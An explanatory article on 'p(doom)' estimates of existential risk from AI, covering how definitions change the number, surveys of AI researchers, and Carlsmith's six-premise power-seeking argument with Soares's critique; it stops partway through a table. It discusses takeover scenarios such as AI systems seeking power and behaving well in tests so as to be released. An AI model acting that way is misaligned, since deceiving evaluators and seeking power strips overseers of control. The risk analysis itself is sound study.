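# Estimates of extinction risk from AI ("p(doom)") and how much risk would justify continuing frontier development

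## What "p(doom)" measures and why definitions change the number

"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have given widely different figures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put his at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any such number is a wild guess and calls the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer (Scribner, 2026).

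Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't settle how high that probability would have to be before companies and governments should stop frontier development, which means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. Two people can agree on 5% and still disagree about whether 5% is tolerable, because they weigh the benefits of AI differently. But they can't really argue about that until they both know which outcome the 5% refers to, and most quoted figures don't specify it.

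### Where the term came from

The New York Times reported in 2023 that a Boston programmer had first used the term "p(doom)" in 2009. L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Toronto, repeats that account and adds that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term. The programmer was apparently Tim Tyler, who posted comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. In 2010 Tyler, a sceptic, warned readers who wanted to know p(doom) not to ask an organisation that raises money by announcing doom.

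Yudkowsky dislikes the term "p(doom)", and his part in spreading it is less clear than "popularised" suggests. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, only for them to invent p(doom) and trade that instead. The post's writer had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the term. One reader blamed "Death with Dignity", an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky wrote about humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't). Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. It seems that he helped create a culture of putting probabilities on extinction, and that other people then settled on p(doom).

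The term spread beyond that culture in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began warning publicly of the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google that May so he could speak freely. A mass audience came only in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, posted a warning that drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared this with the 6.1 million views of a very similar post by someone resigning from OpenAI in 2024.

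Loose definitions of p(doom) are a bigger problem for newspaper readers than for specialists, who can ask each other what they mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* places an Anthropic researcher's figure of over 10% for human extinction within a decade close to two other estimates: Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, with no period given, and a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Only the first comes with both a defined outcome and a period. The article also notes that a researcher may give a 10% p(doom) to express enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's safety chief giving one-in-ten odds of disaster.

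### What sort of probability it is

Some probabilities are frequencies that anyone can check against records. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, who used London parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Nobody can calculate the probability of AI catastrophe this way, because there are no past civilisations that built advanced AI whose outcomes we could count.

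P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what she knows. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an introductory article, compares it with a sports match between teams that have never met. A spectator can still give one team a 20% chance of winning, which means she should be indifferent to a bet that pays her $4 if the team wins and costs her $1 if it loses.

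Beliefs like p(doom) are usually defined through betting, but *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that this doesn't work for human extinction, because the winner couldn't use the money. Comparing how likely two events seem avoids the problem, since it requires no payout. A person whose p(doom) is 10% finds catastrophe about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

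A p(doom) figure can have a clear meaning and still be inaccurate. People's figures can change with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new. Hinton told CNN that people who give such estimates, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling". The AI researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a figure, arguing that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they matter more than they do.

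The case for using numbers is that words are even less clear. Two people who disagree about the risk may both call themselves optimistic, one meaning a risk below 1% and the other a risk below 20%. A range is often a good compromise. "Between 5% and 30%" is more informative than "quite possible" and doesn't imply the precision of "17%".

### Four choices inside the number

#### Outcome

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that are all called "doom". Extinction means no human is left alive. Irreversible collapse means there are survivors, but they can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost any real influence over their future and any realistic way of regaining it.

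Extinction is harder to argue for than disempowerment. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why no scattered population survives or adapts, whereas disempowerment could happen without any disaster, through people gradually delegating decisions to AI. Existential catastrophe includes both outcomes, so a person's figure for it can't be lower than her figure for extinction and may be much higher. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote in 2023 that he gave about 50% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only about 20% to an AI takeover, and either number could be reported as his p(doom).

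Catastrophic risk is a lesser category that often gets mixed in. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Forecasters sometimes ask specifically about the death of a tenth of humanity, which must be at least as likely as extinction because extinction includes it. It could still be less likely than existential catastrophe as a whole, because permanent disempowerment is existential but might kill nobody.

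#### Conditions

A conditional estimate is the probability of an event if something else happens first. For AI risk, the condition is usually that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People often give these estimates without stating the condition.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance if it does arrive. Her chance that both things happen is

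0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12%.

If she sees no other way AI could cause a catastrophe, her unconditional estimate is 12%. A second forecaster with the same beliefs may answer "20%", because he takes the question to be about what would happen if superintelligence were built. An interviewer who compares the two answers would wrongly report that the forecasters disagree.

Assumptions about how people will respond can change the figure again. Suppose the 20% is an average over two futures that she thinks equally likely. In one, governments impose strict controls and the risk is 5%; in the other, nobody intervenes and the risk is 35%. She can truthfully say 12%, 20% or 35%. The 35% figure is a warning about what happens if nobody intervenes. If people heed it, it will have helped make the outcome less likely, but listeners who took it for an unconditional prediction will think she was wrong.

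Forecasters can also give the same p(doom) while disagreeing about the risk and what to do about it. A third forecaster might think superintelligence is unlikely by 2040 (15%) but very likely to be fatal if it arrives (80%), which again multiplies to 12%. He would see little urgency this decade but want a complete ban on building superintelligence, while the first forecaster might focus on making it safe.

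Yudkowsky makes both complaints in his thread. He wants estimates that depend on what people do, and he notes that people with the same number may have "wildly different models". He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Readers of the thread found that question ambiguous too. They asked whether he meant a treaty, a national regulator's policy or a single company's, and how much risk could remain before a policy no longer counted as prevention, since no policy reduces the risk to zero. Answering the second question seems to require a probability again.

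A smaller fix is to ask for two numbers. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the figure into the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI. The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's thread suggests separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk with everything considered. One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first of those numbers could greatly overstate the danger, and people would still quote it as a forecast. The reader seems right about how people quote numbers, which is a reason to state the condition every time.

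#### Horizon

The horizon is the period that an estimate covers. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists things people mean by the term, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Other items have no dates, only "shortly afterwards", meaning after AGI or superintelligence arrives.

Converting each figure into a yearly risk makes different horizons comparable. If the yearly risk is *r* and stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. That has to equal 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk over the whole period. Solving for *r* gives

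*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

For a 10% risk over ten years, the annual risk is 1 − 0.9^(0.1), or about 1.05%. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut becomes very inaccurate when the risk is high.

| Stated risk | Yearly risk over 10 years | Yearly risk over 74 years (2026 to 2100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 6.70% | 0.93% |
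| 90% | 20.57% | 3.06% |

A 10% risk within a decade implies a yearly risk of about 1.05%, more than seven times the yearly risk implied by 10% by 2100. If that 1.05% yearly risk lasted until 2100, the cumulative risk would be about 54%.

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which hardly anyone believes about AI. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect the danger to be concentrated around the time it arrives. The yearly figure is therefore an average, useful for comparing one claim with another or with the yearly risk of something familiar, but a poor guide to next year's risk. The formula can't be applied to King's undated conditional estimates without a forecast of when the technology will arrive.

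#### Cause

Some people count only catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control, while others also include people using AI as a weapon. Grey and Segerie divide the causes into misuse, such as a group designing a pathogen with AI help; misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, where AI spreads through the economy and politics until people have little power left, though no single system has misbehaved.

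A person might give existential catastrophe a 3% chance from misalignment, 2% from misuse and 1% from systemic change. Her total is about 6% if the three rarely overlap, but she may well answer "3%" if she thinks the question is only about misaligned AI. In practice the causes do overlap. If a company cuts its safety tests to beat a rival and then loses control of its system, the resulting catastrophe could fall into two of these categories, and adding their probabilities would count it twice.

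The wording of a question can exclude some causes of catastrophe. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. In one of its two questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A dictator using obedient AI to take permanent power would not count, so a respondent who mainly feared that outcome could be very worried about AI and still give a very low number.

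The cause of the risk also affects which remedies would work. Restricting who can use a powerful model may greatly reduce misuse but do nothing about a model that is dangerous even when only its developer uses it.

### Medians and means

A summary of several people's estimates can use the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked, or the mean, which is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried person's answer rises to 97%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%.

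Answers about AI catastrophe tend to include many low figures and a smaller number of very high ones, so the mean is usually well above the median. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The median is the middle respondent's answer, while the mean rises in proportion to how high the highest answers are. Headlines could therefore report the same answers as "researchers put the risk at 5%" or "researchers put the risk at 14%".

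## Surveys of AI researchers

The 5% and 14.4% come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Grace's team collected answers for the newest round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that researchers' median answer to the main extinction question in that round was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. How reliable these figures are depends on who replied and exactly what they were asked.

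### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has published at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. In 2023 that was about 20,000 people. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk, so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to open it. AI Impacts sends an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards, and pays respondents about $50 each, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

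At each stage, the survey software randomly assigns each respondent one of several questions, or one of several versions of a question. Nobody answers every question, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, though some readers saw the small totals and assumed that respondents had skipped the questions about extinction.

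Three versions of the main question share one outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the horizon:

- **General:** how likely is it that "future AI advances" cause this outcome? There is no deadline.
- **Loss of control:** how likely is it that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it?
- **Hundred-year:** how likely is it that future AI advances cause it "within the next 100 years"?

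In 2023, about half the respondents got the general version of the question, and about a quarter got each of the others. The 14.4% mean is from the hundred-year version. The general version received 1,321 answers, with a mean of 16.2%. Both versions had a median of 5%.

Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assumed that such machines would eventually exist and divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. These estimates are conditional on such machines existing, whereas in the three extinction questions respondents had to account for the chance that nobody ever builds very advanced AI.

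### Results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has kept almost all its questions the same between rounds (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so readers can compare the answers over time.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Venues | Median, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 5% |
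| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% |

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

Grace's team pooled the answers to the three versions of the extinction question. The 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents putting the probability at 10% or higher and 26% putting it at 25% or higher. The 49% who answered below 10% contributed at most about 5 points to the mean, so most of it comes from the other respondents.

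Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried between late 2023 and late 2024, but nowhere near twice as worried, even though the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answering questions like this favour round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% for a long time and then jump to 10% when a few more people give the higher answer. The median only just reached 10%, since 51% of the pooled sample answered 10% or above. Sampling error on that 51% is about 2.5 percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who didn't reply.

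The figures should also be quoted with the full outcome in the question, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, left out disempowerment when he told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if people keep building it. AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may well account for only a small share of the probability, because some respondents wrote in about other disasters when they had the chance. The survey can't separate the two outcomes, since a respondent who gives 9% to disempowerment and 1% to extinction enters the same 10% as someone who thinks the reverse.

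In the 2023 round, 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These views are consistent, since good outcomes can be more likely overall even if there is a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

### Why a narrower question got a higher answer

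In 2023 the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice the median for the general question. One person could not consistently give both answers, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy humanity, but AI Impacts put the two questions to different people.

Chance could partly explain the difference between the medians, since a small difference between the groups can make the median jump from one round number to another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 51% must be for the loss-of-control question, the only one with a median of 10%. If two in every hundred people who answered that question had written 5% instead, its median would have dropped below 10%.

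But the 2022 round had the same pattern, 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control, which would be odd if the difference were due to chance. More likely, the wording changes what people think of. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story to be more probable than the general category it belongs to, because the story shows them how it could happen. The question about an inability to control AI gives respondents a route to catastrophe, while those asked about "future AI advances" have to think of their own.

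If this is right, either the general figure is too low, because respondents failed to think of ways things could go wrong, or the loss-of-control figure is too high, because the question made one scenario too vivid. The survey can't show which. AI Impacts concludes only that the typical respondent gives at least a 5% chance to AI ever causing such an outcome, since every version of the question had a median of at least 5%.

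Wording makes a much bigger difference to researchers' dates. In the 2024 round they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. In 2023 the gap was 69 years (2047 and 2116). Grace and her co-authors say it isn't clear why. A difference between 5% and 10% is mild by comparison, but the gap in dates is a good reason to doubt that respondents have a settled forecast that they would give in answer to any reasonable question.

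### Who replies

Critics say that worried researchers are more likely to reply. The response rates, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, are low enough to make this possible. If only a third of the people who didn't reply in 2024 would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 35%, instead of the 51% among those who replied. There is no evidence for the one-third figure, but the replies alone can't rule it out.

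AI Impacts answers that its response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with around 10% to be expected when the list of invitees is longer than 20,000. That is a fair defence of the team's effort, though it doesn't show that the people who replied are typical. Its other replies are better:

- Few people see an extinction question and leave. The first mention of extinction comes on the third page, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if the missing people were exactly the least worried ones, the median would still have been 5%.
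- People who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median. Respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and it's hard to believe that fear of AI drew them to the survey.
- The known imbalances are small or point the other way. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risks.

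AI safety specialists probably do reply more often. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of such machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the share of specialists. Even if all of them gave the highest answers, removing them would leave the median at 5%, which was the answer at about the 45th percentile of the full sample. But if a tenth of the 2024 sample were specialists with the highest answers, removing them would leave only about 45% of respondents at 10% or above, and the median would fall below 10%. So "at least 5%" is a much safer summary of what researchers think than "10%".

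None of this accounts for people who don't take part because they find the exercise silly. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said that one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is.

Staff at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, according to its authors, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. It isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the result. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI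 progress could become explosive. People who expect faster progress might expect less time to make AI safe, but company researchers might also have more faith in their own employer's safety work. When AI Impacts compared respondents from industry and academia in 2023, both groups had a median of at least 5%.

### Whether the question suggests the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea. A person who had never considered it might feel that 0% is arrogant and write 5% to avoid dismissing the possibility.

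Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gave one group of people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got an ordinary question. If AI researchers behaved the same way, their 5% estimate would be very weak evidence of the actual risk.

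Grace doubts that respondents who answer 5% really have a tiny number in mind. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why she would write 5%. Many respondents also gave answers far above 10%, which can't plausibly be tiny numbers badly expressed. And if careful thought led people to tiny numbers, those who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. These are good arguments against the idea that respondents know the true figure and round it badly, but weaker ones against the worry that many respondents have no figure in mind until asked. AI Impacts itself calls the answers inconsistent across wordings and says readers should treat them as rough estimates.

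Published results could also influence later answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's question. Their typical answer was close to the researchers' 2024 median, but the paper warns that the models are probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Researchers read those polls too, and the survey invitation links to earlier rounds, although AI Impacts says the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence.

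A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, in what it calls the largest international survey of AI researchers. It asked them "What worries you most about AI?", which let them name their own worries without suggesting extinction. Only about 3% named existential risk. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not".

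That number is good evidence of what is on researchers' minds but poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance may well worry more about the fake videos she already sees every day. Respondents in AI Impacts' 2024 round ranked their concerns similarly, with 83% saying that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern and 46% saying so about very powerful AI with badly set goals. The University College London team says that the value of its answers lies in showing how researchers perceive risk, and that they have little predictive power.

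The London sample isn't obviously better either. Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which also complains that the team used an opaque method to choose whom to survey and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is criticising a rival, but anyone who considers a low response rate a serious flaw in one survey should also count it against the other.

### Familiarity and selection

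Most people who publish AI research don't study catastrophic risk. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about ideas from AI safety and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

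The experts in Field's survey fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they can't. Reading more might change some sceptics' minds, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and people who find it absurd tend to stop early. Familiarity and concern would therefore be linked even if reading changed nobody's mind. Separating the two effects would require teaching the ideas to randomly chosen researchers and comparing their answers with those of researchers who hadn't been taught them.

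The same problem is more severe in polls of AI safety specialists. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security brought together leading figures from AI safety and existential risk research. In a February 2026 survey, the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. That median is 2.5 times the median in AI Impacts' 2024 round.

These specialists' view deserves attention because they have thought about the question for much longer than the average conference author. But they also found the risk serious enough to build careers on it, so it is hard to say how much of their estimate comes from studying the risk and how much from who chooses to study it. The summit's 25% therefore can't be taken as the view of AI researchers in general. AI Impacts' figures cover that wider group, but they don't measure what its members would believe after years of study.

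Small polls can also pick up clusters of like-minded colleagues. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of control over humanity's future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may well have discussed the question with each other, so their answers shouldn't be treated as independent. Others in the poll thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A median leaves out people who refuse to give a number, although refusing may be a considered judgement about the evidence.

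### What researchers say about pace

In November 2026 Digital Journal reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The survey appears to be a poll by the technology publication Cybernews. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 103 people took part in the poll online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that hadn't been peer reviewed.

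Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted to stop it temporarily, a combined total of about 55%. Only about 16 people chose the temporary pause. A quarter of respondents preferred to keep the present pace.

With a sample this small, the margin of error on 55% is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half. Even that margin assumes that Cybernews chose its respondents at random from all AI researchers, and there is no such claim in either account of the poll. Cybernews also asked its questions just weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when warnings about AI were all over the news, which may have affected the answers. The poll suggests that many researchers had become uneasy by that October, but it is too weak to support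 much more than that.

An earlier and probably much larger survey, apparently the University College London one, also found more researchers against developing AI as quickly as possible (four in ten) than in favor of it (29%), according to Tech Brew (2025). But a researcher could oppose developing AI as quickly as possible and still be happy with the current speed.

More informatively, AI Impacts asks respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. A larger share, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.

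In the same survey round, about 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but only 34% wanted slower development. Even if everyone who wanted this was among that 51%, about 17% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher and still did not prefer to slow down. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the danger, and others that a slower pace wouldn't make AI safer.

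## How individual researchers reason their way to a number

Most people who answer surveys don't show how they reached their figures. A few researchers have done so in detail, usually by splitting the route to catastrophe into steps. They ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

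Joseph Carlsmith applied this rule in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He considered one route to existential catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

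### Carlsmith's six premises

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion), they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.
2. Incentives, 80%. Companies or governments have strong reasons to build such systems.
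3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
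6. Catastrophe, 95%. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith's first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%, his implied chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster of this kind by 2070. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so such a disaster could fall far short of ending human control. He thought people would more likely than not stop the process before they lost control.

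Each number depends heavily on judgement. For the third premise, Carlsmith thought developers might get rid of most power-seeking by training hard against it, and that tests would expose many faulty systems before anyone used them. But a system might behave well in tests in order to be released, and a company under pressure might release a system it had doubts about. He settled on 40%, though someone who read the same pages could reasonably choose 20% or 70%.

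In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say which premises had changed, but fairly modest changes to two of them would be enough. He has said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, disempowerment, because a world that lets AI do a trillion dollars of damage may also fail to stop it. The first premise, timelines, also looks more likely than it did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for when AI will do every economically valuable task better than people. Raising timelines from 65% to 95% increases the product of the premises from 5.1% to 7.5%. Raising disempowerment from 40% to 60% as well increases it to 11.3%.

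When Carlsmith assigned low and high values to all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues heavily selected for being worried about it.

### The multiple-stage objection

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his method pushes the estimate down, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a much lower number even when each step is very likely. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic blogger, points out that five steps at 90% each multiply to only 59%. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy".

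Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the objection at length in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they drift towards 50% for each step. With *n* steps, the answer then drifts towards 1 in 2^*n* whatever the subject, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

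Multiplying is perfectly valid if each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires three separate safety failures. A forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careless, with a 90% chance of each failure, or careful, with a 10% chance of each. Before anything happens, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless. Given that failure, the chance of the second is 82%, and given both, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct product is

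0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365, or 36.5%,

almost three times as high.

Carlsmith had raised the same concern in his report and tried to deal with it by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for a catastrophe given the first two, which again comes to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because, as he admitted, he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

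Carlsmith also rewrote the premises as statements about things going well. Soares thought this missed the point, since in that version any one piece of good news is enough for humanity to survive, so listing several makes survival look likely. He wanted an argument in which survival also needs several things to go right. For example, suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and competent, safety-conscious researchers (60%). Survival then has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three, so the 22.5% is too low for much the same reason that Soares thinks the 5% risk estimate is too low.

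Carlsmith's more general answer is that some claims require many things to happen. To estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it makes sense to break the prediction into parts and multiply their conditional probabilities. Leaving the steps out can make an unlikely story sound like a single plausible event. He thinks an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that the technology arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that people fail to do so. That seems right, so the objection is a reason to recheck each conditional probability but not to stop multiplying.

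Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates differ mostly because the two men disagree about AI, not because of how many premises they use. Soares's figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even this a bit low. Using six premises lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, to 69%, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart on the same three premises.

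Part of that gap comes from how Soares and Carlsmith expect people to respond to a serious accident. Soares thinks AI systems will pass quickly from being too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage to being strong enough to kill everyone, so there may never be a warning. If there is one, he expects people to waste it. He thinks they wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic by continuing to allow research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he thinks governments would respond with research bans and perhaps threats of war if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people. He notes that the public reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island.

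The opposite criticism is that 5% is too high. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates treats the premises as ranges instead of single numbers, arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6%, and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. When you multiply several uncertain numbers, most combinations include at least one low value, and only a few give a large product. But those few still matter for decisions. A person who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 40% should bet as if it were 20.5%, even though there is an even chance that it is only 1%.

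### How superforecasters answered the same questions

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Superforecasters are people selected for an outstanding record on scored short-run questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

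| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
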